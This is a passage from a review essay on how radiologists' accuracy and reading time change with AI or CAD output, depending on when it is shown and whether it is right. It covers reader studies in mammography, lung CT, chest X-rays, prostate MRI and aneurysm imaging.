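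Sensitivity and specificity do not usually rise together. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung-screening research, found that concurrent AI raised sensitivity and lowered specificity in seven studies of trained radiologists. For nodules large enough to need follow-up, sensitivity rose by 5 to 13 points and specificity fell by 3 to 6.

The choice of cases may explain part of the difference. A third of Conant and colleagues' cancer-free examinations came from women who had needed a biopsy, and others came from women whom a radiologist had recalled. Readers had neither earlier images nor medical histories, and without AI they raised a false alarm on 38% of the cancer-free examinations. The AI thus had many opportunities to prevent false alarms. It would have fewer in ordinary screening, where far fewer examinations look suspicious.

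An older mammography experiment found a much less favourable trade-off between sensitivity and false recalls. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 examinations, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found only after a normal screening result. CAD raised sensitivity from 32% to 42%, but it also raised false recalls from 17% to 24%, with an increase for every radiologist. The software marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31 cancer cases and put at least one mark on 82% of the cancer-free examinations. Readers could still benefit from inspecting each marked place, but the presence of a mark alone was very weak evidence of cancer.

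### A second look that changed little

Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, tested a commercial AI program on MRI scans of 100 men, 26 of whom had clinically significant cancer. Despite the title, the study used the second-read order, in which six readers interpreted each scan unaided and saw the AI's output immediately afterwards. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, a chest X-ray experiment, also misleadingly uses "concurrent" for a design in which radiologists read each case unaided first. Comparing orders by the researchers' labels will therefore put some results in the wrong group.

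AI barely changed the prostate readers' performance. Their AUC was 0.86 before AI assistance and 0.87 after, sensitivity fell from 89% to 87%, and specificity stayed at 73%. They changed only 35 of their 600 ratings. People in another two-step experiment also rarely revised their first answers.

Some of the few changes readers made were harmful. They lowered 15 suspicious ratings, five of them for patients with a serious cancer, and raised eight low ratings, one of them for a patient with a serious cancer. The net loss was four correct answers among 156 readings of patients with cancer (six readers times 26 patients), which accounts for the two-point fall in sensitivity. Following the rule against dropping a finding because it is unmarked would have prevented most of this loss.

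Ponsiglione and colleagues mention two other prostate experiments that found a benefit, one with the same software. In both, readers interpreted the scans in separate sessions weeks apart. After that gap, readers can't simply repeat their earlier answer, so this design probably leaves more room for AI to change the result. The readers in Ponsiglione and colleagues' own experiment also worked at a specialist cancer centre and knew each patient's blood-test results, so they had less to gain from help. Still, a clinic that used the second-read order would show the AI output straight after the first reading, as their experiment did.

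### Keeping the two opinions apart

A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen, led by Steven Schalekamp, asked whether CAD could replace a second human reader. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* describes how 12 readers, half of them trainees, scored 300 chest X-rays for nodules, and how the researchers then averaged pairs of scores that referred to the same place. No reader saw the software's marks. Average sensitivity was 64% for one reader, 67.8% for one reader combined with CAD and 73.1% for two readers. (These are averages over the range of specificities from 80% to 100%.)

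In that range the software's sensitivity was only 35%, lower than the weakest reader's, yet adding it helped, presumably because its mistakes differed from the readers'. The best reader gained more from CAD than from being paired with colleagues, but three of the 12 readers did worse with CAD. The experiment shows what software can contribute when a formula gives its score a fixed weight, but not what readers would have done if they had seen its marks.

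*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) simulated independent double reading with 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye, which three specialists had separately labelled for three diseases. The AI and one specialist each gave an answer, and a second specialist settled any disagreement. This required 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 when all the readers were human.

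With AI, accuracy fell little or not at all for two of the diseases. Sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy, which damages blood vessels in the retina, was 97.4% without AI and between 95.9% and 96.8% with it. Sensitivity for a blocked retinal vein was at least as high with AI as without it. The specialists often disagreed on macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. Sensitivity for it was 84.5% without AI and 84.2%, 91.6% or 95.0% with it, depending on which two specialists took part. Specificity for this disease fell from 100% without AI to as low as 97.8% with it.

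The comparison probably makes the all-human version look more accurate than it is. The correct diagnoses were initially based on the same three specialists' labels, so the majority of those specialists would seldom differ from them. The workflow was also much better at correcting the AI's false alarms than its misses. For macular degeneration, it corrected at least 64% of the false alarms but at most 20 of the 67 diseased photographs that the AI had missed. Both specialists had to disagree with the AI to reverse either kind of error, so in at least 47 of those 67 photographs, one or both of them had also missed the disease.

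In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists read mammograms of 220 women with a first reader's marks already visible, so the second reading was not independent. The first reader was either an AI or another radiologist. The second reader's decision was correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI had gone first and 85.0% when a radiologist had. The AI's specificity was much lower than that of the human first readers (71.5% against 84.5%), and the second readers did not fully make up the difference.

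The second readers, however, seem to have checked the AI's marks more sceptically than a colleague's. For first reads that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the marks came from the AI. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers corrected false alarms more often than misses, reversing 193 of 394 false alarms but finding only 20 of 52 missed cancers.

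### The price of a second look

In the lung experiment by Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues, the second-read order took 78 seconds longer per scan than the concurrent order, or nearly 22 hours longer over 1,000 scans. If 100 of those scans contain a nodule that needs treatment, and the second-read order finds two more nodules in every hundred, as the sensitivities in the Taiwanese experiment suggest, each extra nodule takes about 11 hours of a radiologist's time to find. If the true difference were seven in every hundred, each would take about three hours, and if there were no difference, the extra 22 hours would find no more nodules. None of the experiments is precise enough to tell these possibilities apart.

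A clinic could also use that time for another human reader. In Verona, one reading with second-read software took 330 seconds, longer than two unaided readings at 135 seconds each. The software made about four false marks and 1.6 true ones per scan, so the second step took roughly 35 seconds per mark. Schalekamp's results suggest that two people together may find more than a single person using weak software, though his experiment used chest X-rays and a different program.

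Concurrent marks save the most time when there are many images to search. They cut reading time by about half in the tomosynthesis experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, where readers searched stacks of brain images for bulges in arteries, AI help cut it by 24%, from 179 to 136 seconds. Ordinary mammograms have only four images, and the eye-tracking experiment by Gommers and colleagues described earlier found no difference in reading time, according to Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025). Sensitivity and specificity did not differ either, although the AUC rose. An experiment by Lemke and colleagues, reported in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* (2026), had the opposite result, with faster reading but no improvement in accuracy.

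AI can save a little time even on a single X-ray, but mainly when it finds nothing. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays in their daily work, with AI output available for two months and hidden for two. The average reading took 13.3 seconds with AI and 14.8 without. When the AI found nothing, the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds, but when it flagged something, the time barely changed. This saving carries a risk, because the AI gives no warning of an abnormality it has missed. Many of the images read faster were surely normal, and saving time on those is a benefit, but reading times alone cannot show whether radiologists still checked the images carefully enough.

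### Why the results differ

How much an aid helps seems to depend more on how the reader's accuracy compares with the software's than on when the reader sees the output. Inexperienced readers make more errors that an aid could correct, but the aid has to be good enough to correct them. In the aneurysm experiment, AI raised inexperienced readers' sensitivity from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a change that could be due to chance. The most experienced readers already found 97% of patients with an aneurysm, so they had little room to improve. With older mammography software, by contrast, trainees improved no more than specialists. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, sensitivity rose from 75% to 78% among 13 trainees and from 81% to 84% among seven breast radiologists.

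Marks made by people affect radiologists much as software marks do. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists read lung scans on which radiographers, the staff who normally take the images, had already marked possible nodules. Sensitivity rose for every radiologist except the one whose sensitivity was already highest. Reading time fell and false alarms increased.

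Differences in software and cases also make it unsafe to compare second-read results from one study with concurrent results from another. Among the lung studies in the 2026 review, sensitivity with AI ranged from 38% to 86% in the second-read order and from 80% to 84% in the concurrent order. These ranges are weak evidence for concurrent display because the second-read studies included older programs and sets of cases in which unaided readers found as few as 21% of the nodules. Unaided readers in the concurrent studies found at least 64%.

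In the second-read order, each false mark adds work after readers have finished searching, so a program that makes many is slow to use even if readers reject them all. In the concurrent order, readers can dismiss false marks as they search, but many marks may distract them from the rest of the image. Newer programs that make fewer false marks should therefore reduce the time advantage of concurrent display. The experiments in the table do not test this, because none varied the number of false marks while holding the software's sensitivity constant.

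Many of the disagreements may be noise. Ten or twenty readers cannot make up for a small set of cases, because a few unusual polyps or nodules will affect every reader's results. The 2026 review pooled the two lung studies that timed concurrent reading and found an average saving of 11 seconds, with a confidence interval from 499 seconds saved to 476 seconds lost. In one of those studies, the Verona experiment, the timing compared trainees with qualified radiologists. A finding of "no significant difference" from data like these is compatible with a large advantage for either order. The strongest evidence that the orders are nearly equal in accuracy comes from the Siemens experiment, which had the most readers and cases and found AUCs only 0.002 apart. But its case set, like most in these studies, contained far more disease than a screening clinic sees, which is one reason laboratory gains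 may not appear in practice.

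## Experiments on answering before seeing the AI

The prostate readers described above, who answered before they saw the AI's output, changed only 35 of their 600 ratings. Other experiments show how often people stick to a first answer and whether they do so in the right cases.

### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. An AI program gave its confidence in every finding and put a red triangle beside any that reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight saw it only after giving all their answers for an X-ray, and could then revise them. The researchers favoured X-rays on which a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had disagreed, and they counted a finding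 as truly present if at least half of that panel had reported it.

| | AI from the start (11 readers) | AI after a first answer (8 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that readers called present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that readers called present | 7% | 8% |
| Jump in "present" answers at the 60% threshold | 24 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, clearest findings | 96% | 94% |
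| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, clearest findings | 62% | 66% |
| X-rays on which readers found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

("Clearest findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.)

Comparing findings just below and just above the threshold helps isolate the effect of the red triangle, because the AI's confidence is almost the same at 59% and 61% but only the finding at 61% gets a triangle. Readers who saw the AI from the start said a finding was present 20% of the time when it was just below the threshold and 48% of the time when it was just above. For readers who answered before seeing the AI, the figures were 25% and 40%.

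The eight readers who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. In 47 of those changes, they accepted an AI flag they had initially disagreed with. The AI flagged about 11% of findings, or roughly 1,160 across the eight readers, so the 47 changes raised the share of flagged findings they called present from about 61% to 65%. If the other eleven readers would also have called 61% present without AI, seeing the flags immediately raised their share by ten points, compared with four for those who answered first.

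The earlier model of gains and losses assumed that readers act on half of the helpful marks they see after giving a first answer. These readers accepted only about a tenth of the flags they had disagreed with, but many of their refusals were correct because nearly half of the AI's flags were false.

Readers who saw the AI's output immediately agreed with it more but were little more accurate, even though the AI was right on 94% of findings, more often than either group. They also followed it more often when it was wrong. Among the clearest findings, they accepted 41% of its false flags, compared with 36% for readers who answered first. When the AI was right, they did better only because they raised fewer false alarms. They missed slightly more of the findings it had correctly flagged (11% against 8%). Any of these differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

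Seeing the AI's flags early had little influence on how often radiologists reported findings that needed urgent care. They called 67% of these findings present when they saw the flags from the start and 65% when they answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked more carefully when more was at stake.

Seeing the AI before answering also made readers doubt themselves more. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for readers who had answered first. For urgent findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Giving a provisional answer first therefore seems to protect readers from the AI's mistakes partly by making them pay less attention when it disagrees with them.

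Answering first did not take longer on average. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per X-ray, and readers who had already answered often looked only briefly at the AI's output. By contrast, the lung CT readers described earlier needed 78 seconds more in the second-read order. But speeds varied so widely among the X-ray readers that the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of a minute.

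These results are tentative because there were only 19 readers. The researchers estimated in advance that they had about a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected, and they accepted a more lenient standard of significance than usual. The difference between 71% and 65% meets that standard but not the usual one. The AI's accuracy also favoured showing it early, since following an AI that is usually right tends to help. Following a weaker AI could have made the early group less accurate.

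### A larger experiment with chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, worked with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI program's probability for each disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the program did not use. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues judged the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. They used three designs:

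- In Design 1, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 under each combination of AI and history.
- In Design 2, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
- In Design 3, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then the same 50 with it.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predicted probability of disease shrank the average gap between their answer and the AI's by 18% but did not reduce their average error, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced that error by 4%. The AI's output made radiologists more accurate when it gave a very low probability of disease and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate.

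The experiment found no improvement in the probabilities that radiologists gave for two broad types of abnormality, but this result depends somewhat on the measure. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the experiment's public dataset, Collab-CXR, using yes-or-no answers for 15 types of finding. Accuracy then rose slightly with AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%.

### Measuring underweighting and assumed independence

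To find out why a good AI helped so little, Agarwal and colleagues compared what the same radiologist said about the same X-ray with and without AI. Only Designs 2 and 3 allow this. They fitted the equation

log(odds reported with AI) = *b* × (AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds reported alone)

where the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more common its score is among patients with the disease than among those without it. Someone who combined the two sources correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias when it is larger. Their best estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. The weight on the AI is close to the quarter that Kong and colleagues estimated for online workers advised by a chatbot.

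Radiologists behaved as if the AI's opinion were independent of their own, although both had looked at the same X-ray. The test compared two ways of calculating the AI's evidence. The first measures how the AI's score relates to disease among all patients, and so treats everything in the score as new to the radiologist. The second measures that relationship among patients whom the radiologist had already rated similarly, and so counts only what the AI adds. The first predicted the radiologists' answers much better, whereas the second should have done so if they had allowed for the overlap.

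Suppose a radiologist alone puts the probability of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's score is ten times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. If all of that evidence were new to the radiologist, the correct probability would be 71%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist says 35%. If the radiologist had already noticed most of what the score reflects, the score should only double the odds, and the correct probability would be 33%. The radiologist's answer would then be nearly right because the two mistakes almost cancel out.

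They don't cancel when the overlap reverses the meaning of the AI's score. About 15% of the experts' verdicts in this experiment were positive, so an AI score of 30% looks like evidence of disease. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious shadow and estimated 50% should perhaps lower that estimate on learning that the AI gave only 30% from the same shadow. The radiologists tended to raise theirs. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the AI's score, taken by itself, pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases its output increased the average error. In about a quarter of assessments, the score pointed the right way without overstating the evidence, and the error fell substantially. In the remaining half, the error rose a little, which was enough to bring the overall effect close to zero.

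### Did the order matter?

Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that order had distorted their results. In Design 2, radiologists who had seen the AI's answer for a patient in one session gave answers no closer to it in the next session. The effect of AI was also much the same when the analysis included only each radiologist's first condition. In Design 3, where everyone answered before seeing the AI, it changed radiologists' answers about as much as it did in Design 1.

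That seems hard to reconcile with the veterinary radiologists, who hardly changed their answers once they had given them. One difference is that the radiologists in Design 3 finished all 50 patients before starting again with AI, so they were giving a fresh answer, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to reopen one they had just completed. As Martin points out, Design 3 also mixes the effect of AI with the effect of reading an X-ray a second time.

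The experiment may contain a more direct test, because Martin found that the analysis code for an earlier paper on it, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, separates participants who saw the AI's output at once from those who saw it in sequence. The public data do not identify each participant's group, so outside researchers cannot use them to compare the two.

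### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

If radiologists combine the AI's opinion with their own this badly, a clinic might do better to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide whether a patient has airspace opacity, cloudy patches in the lungs. For each AI score, they compared the cost of errors by the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI, adding $10 per patient for a radiologist's time.

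The AI did better alone than a radiologist who could see its score when it was confident that the lungs were clear, but when it was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing the score. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI output. The best policy therefore seldom had radiologists read with AI. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI decided nearly every case. If a miss was costly enough, radiologists decided 51% of cases, mostly without AI. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, this division lowered the cost of errors and saved $4.90 per patient.

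In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a broader case for dividing the work. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the arrangements they propose. AI could assemble the patient's background before the radiologist reads the images, it could write the report afterwards, or AI and radiologists could take different cases, with some still handled jointly. They argue that separate duties avoid both automation neglect and automation bias, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, which also notes that Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company. In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026), Rajpurkar suggested letting AI read the cases it is confident about and showing its output on the others only to clinicians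 who are unsure. His suggestion closely follows the pattern in the experiment, but nobody in the experiment worked under such a rule.

There is also a practical argument from *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, whose model of future workloads predicts that handing whole studies to AI would reduce radiologists' work more than current detection and triage tools do.

The main objection concerns the cases that no radiologist would see. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, concludes that AI has performed most consistently as a supervised second reader or a triage tool. It advises against ruling out serious disease on a negative AI result alone, because AI is less sensitive to subtle abnormalities. A negative result can look very reliable simply because few patients are ill. But only one of the 21 studies was a randomised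 trial, so the evidence for supervised use is not strong either.

The AI's advantage in the chest X-ray experiment also depends on the reference standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five experts with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI outperformed only 43% of the radiologists instead of 78%. That standard may be biased towards the participants, but anyone deciding whether to let the AI decide alone needs to know who is more accurate. Their calculation also treats one disease at a time, and an X-ray without cloudy patches may still show a broken rib. Radiologists may also read differently if they know that the AI has removed the easy cases.

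Another response is to teach radiologists to combine their own opinions with the AI's better. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a radiologist who did this correctly should see the AI's output in many more cases. Martin found that, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from AI. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that feedback on their own mistakes might be a useful part of training. The radiologists in the experiment evidently needed more than the 50 example cases with AI output that they studied beforehand.

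A clinic could also tell the radiologist something about the AI's assessment without revealing its answer. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bondi and colleagues in which people did better when they learned that an AI had passed a case to them but did not see its prediction. Such a message would alert a radiologist to take care without giving them a number to anchor on.

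### Output only on request

With display on request, readers click on a place in the image to see any mark and score there, which makes them look first without requiring a written answer. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a test in which four radiologists and five other trained readers read 120 mammograms with and without this kind of aid. Forty of the mammograms showed cancers that the original screening readers had missed.

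With the aid, average sensitivity at false-positive rates below 10% rose from 25.1% to 34.8%. Average reading time was 85 seconds without the aid and 86 with it. The gain in sensitivity must have come from better judgment, since such aids don't help readers notice what they have overlooked. On average, readers never opened half of the 546 false marks, whereas the concurrent order would have shown them all 546.

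The radiologists gained much less than the other readers. Their sensitivity rose from 24.9% to 29.3% with the aid, and one of the four did worse, while the other readers rose from 25.2% to 39.2%. The researchers also tried averaging each reader's unaided score for a location with the software's score, which would have brought the radiologists to 32.7%, more than they achieved with the aid. This looks like automation neglect again, although four radiologists are too few to be sure. On average, the radiologists also neither opened nor reported 6.5 of the software's 41 correct marks. Showing the marks from the start might have drawn their attention to some of those cancers.

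Having to ask for AI advice does not ensure that people use it critically. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could request AI advice scored about 18 percentage points lower than people without AI, and were far more confident. The advice was presumably often wrong, so this result does not represent the effect of AI help in general.

### Delaying the advice to make people think

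Psychologists and computer scientists have tested similar delays, which they call *cognitive forcing*, on people without specialist training. The program may require a first answer before showing its advice, show the advice only on request, or load it slowly while the person thinks. Fogliato and colleagues summarise the early results. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) found that requiring a first prediction slightly improved final predictions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people who answered first relied less on wrong advice. But Fogliato and two other colleagues later ran an experiment with a set-up similar to Green and Chen's, and detected neither anchoring nor any difference in performance between answering first and seeing the advice first.

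Forcing people to think first also has drawbacks. It usually takes longer, and Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced people's trust in the AI and their willingness to work with it. The veterinary radiologists reacted similarly. Those who answered first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, while those who saw it immediately rated it 4.2, even though both groups took about the same time. The gap between the groups in how often they found the AI useful grew from under 10 percentage points for the first five X-rays to 30 points for the last five. If that trend continued in a clinic, radiologists might soon stop looking at the AI's opinion.

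People sometimes move away from their first answer after seeing advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that people often discount advice far from their initial judgment, but that clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed. The participants in *Stuck on Suggestions* also moved considerably towards the AI's estimates, but a number is easy to adjust slightly, whereas a radiologist who must say "present" or "absent" can become less sure and still give the same answer. Counting changed answers therefore probably understates how much the AI influenced the veterinary radiologists.

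### The price of protection

Answering first protects readers from bad advice but makes them benefit less from good advice, and the veterinary experiment gives a rough idea of the trade-off. For the clearest findings, seeing the AI at once raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. At that rate, early display is better if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The AI in the experiment was right far more often than that, but the threshold is very uncertain because the AI was seldom wrong. Experiments that supply wrong answers on purpose, like that of Dratsch and colleagues, measure the harm more directly.

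An AI's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to whether it passes. Only 7% of the findings in the veterinary experiment were present, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 93% of the time without helping any reader. The relevant measure is how often the AI is right in cases where it could change the reader's mind, and a clinic may not know that.

Not leaving the revision to the person who has just answered may keep the protection while losing less of the good advice. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that readers who disagree with a confident AI on an urgent finding could write down their reasons, or that a second radiologist could decide. They propose this for readers who see the AI at once, but it would suit those who answer first at least as well, since they rarely change their answers. A clinic would have to select which disagreements to treat this way, because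 even after revising their answers, the eight readers disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings, or three to four per X-ray.

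## Experiments in which the AI is wrong

Ordinary reader studies provide little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong, because good software makes few mistakes in any one set of cases. In an English experiment from the early 2000s, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without R2's ImageChecker, and the software did not significantly change their sensitivity or specificity. The set contained 60 cancers, and the software had missed fewer than 20 of them. Researchers who want to study such mistakes therefore collect cases on which the software failed, or invent wrong answers and present them as AI output.

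### Cancers without a mark

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled 60 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. The ImageChecker had marked the cancer in only 10 of the 30 cancer cases. It had marked only other places in 11 and nothing in nine. Twenty readers from the earlier experiment read this set with the marks and found 52% of the cancers. Because that was so low, Alberdi and colleagues had 19 other readers judge the same mammograms without marks. Those readers found 68%.

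The table breaks this difference down by what the software marked. It also includes the cancers that the AI missed in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, and the unmarked cancers in an older CAD reader study that Patient Care reported. The last column corresponds to *c* in the earlier model of gains and losses, the share of cancers that readers would find alone but miss with the AI.

| Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI | Share lost |
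|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues: no marks on the mammogram | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| Alberdi and colleagues: marks only in the wrong places | 66% | 53% | 20% |
| Alberdi and colleagues: cancer correctly marked | 90% | 81% | 10% |
| Taib and colleagues: missed by the AI | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| Patient Care: cancer not marked | 37.4% | 30.1% | 20% |

The third row suggests that the differences in the first two may partly reflect the readers rather than the marks. Readers with marks found fewer cancers even when the marks were correct and should have helped. That difference could be due to chance, but Alberdi and colleagues had not assigned readers to the two groups at random, and the group with marks may have been weaker or less inclined to recall patients. If the readers themselves account for nine percentage points of every difference, the missing marks account for 16 of the 25 points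 lost on unmarked mammograms, and the misplaced marks for only four of 13.

Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers reviewed the 30 cases knowing where each cancer was, and Alberdi and colleagues used their judgments to class six of the cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six excluded, readers found 54% of the unmarked cancers unaided and 33% with the software, a smaller drop but still a large one.

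The readers had good reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. In the earlier experiment, a third of the cases were cancers, but cancers made up only 8% to 25% of the unmarked cases, depending on the set. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers about the change. Few seem to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

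This was nominally the second-read order, since readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. But they recorded their findings on the same printout that carried the marks, so nothing committed them to a first answer. The result therefore suggests that telling people to search first does not protect them, but it does not show whether having them record a first answer would.

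Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses. Readers may have searched unmarked mammograms less carefully, or they may have noticed something doubtful and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. The researchers found some support for the second explanation in the earlier experiment, where readers who had been unsure about a cancer-free mammogram tended to judge it more correctly when they had CAD. The software's makers designed it only to point out places readers might overlook, but readers seem to have used it to help judge places they had already seen.

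Eye tracking has not settled which explanation is right. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 without AI. That difference seems too small to explain why those readers missed nearly half the cancers they would otherwise have found, so a change of judgment is at least as likely as a poorer search.

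### Good readers and weaker ones

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the original experiment with 50 readers and 180 mammograms. Every reader had read every case both with and without CAD, in random order, so differences between groups of readers could not distort the comparison. A reader's change in sensitivity is the share of cancers that CAD helped the reader find minus the share that it made the reader miss, so the average change can be near zero even if CAD often did both.

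To separate the two, Povyakalo and colleagues estimated the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, once from the readings with CAD and once from those without. The impact of CAD is the difference:

impact(*d*, *s*) = *p*_with(*d*, *s*) − *p*_without(*d*, *s*)

The difficulty of a cancer, *d*, is the share of readers who missed it without CAD. A reader's ability, *s*, is their sensitivity plus specificity minus one, also measured without CAD. Someone who guesses would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The real readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

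CAD raised the 44 less able readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or less than one extra cancer detected per reader. It lowered the six best readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), or about two more cancers missed per reader.

This may be because the software had marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. The marks pointed out some easier cancers that weaker readers had overlooked. Weaker readers found only 29% of the harder cancers unaided, so missing marks could do them little harm. The best readers found 40%, and a missing mark could lead them to dismiss some of those. The software and the readers had difficulty with many of the same cancers, which Povyakalo and colleagues describe as a weakness in a decision aid. They also regard their result as consistent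 with a 2001 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments*, in which wrong marks seemed to bias readers.

The best readers may have lost less than this. Anyone chosen for unusually good performance will probably do a little worse next time, with or without CAD. If the six readers' whole advantage on the harder cancers had been luck, they would have fallen from 40% to about 29% on a second unaided reading, which would account for 11 of the 14.5 points. Povyakalo and colleagues think this effect was small, because readers' ability scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity. But they also chose the dividing line between the two groups of readers after seeing where CAD appeared to switch from helping to harming, which tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups.

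Missing marks also don't explain the whole pattern. For a reader as able as the best of the 50, the equations predict the largest fall, from 71% to 28%, on *correctly marked* cancers of middling difficulty. That estimate rests on very few readings. Able readers plausibly have more to lose, since they find more of the cancers that software misses, but this experiment gives only a rough estimate of how much they lose.

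### Marks on healthy tissue

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, described earlier, isolated the opposite error, false positives. In ten of its 20 scans, a commercial program had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm. The other ten contained only correct marks. Nine readers, who did not know this, read each scan twice, once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. When the marks were available, readers had to look at them before the original images, an extreme form of the concurrent order.

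The three least experienced readers, who had at most a year of experience in neuroradiology, gave 30 ratings of the falsely marked places. They were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 ratings without AI and in 7 with the marks, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended rose from 9 to 21. They did not recommend more invasive tests. Three board-certified radiologists were certain in 18 ratings without the marks and 14 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Among three specialist neuroradiologists, the number stayed at 19.

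Most of the ratings that rose had started at "certainly not present", so the marks influenced readers who had been confident as well as those who already had doubts. Two readers said they would feel obliged, for fear of legal trouble, to follow up a finding that the AI had marked even if they did not believe in it. Many also assumed that the makers had tuned the program to miss as little as possible, and so worried little about aneurysms it might have left unmarked. The experiment could not test whether that confidence was safe, because it included no scan on which the program had missed an aneurysm.

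The breast-screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study had a median of 14 years' experience. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had falsely marked, their specificity unexpectedly rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read it unaided, but only two did when the AI showed three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. A low score may well reassure a reader who would otherwise have been more suspicious.

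But the readers always read without AI first and with AI six weeks later. If they had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is the pattern Taib and colleagues found. The missing marks may therefore account for only part of the fall from 71% to 39%. The aneurysm experiment did not have this problem, because its readers saw half the scans with marks and half without in each session.

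### Wrong verdicts

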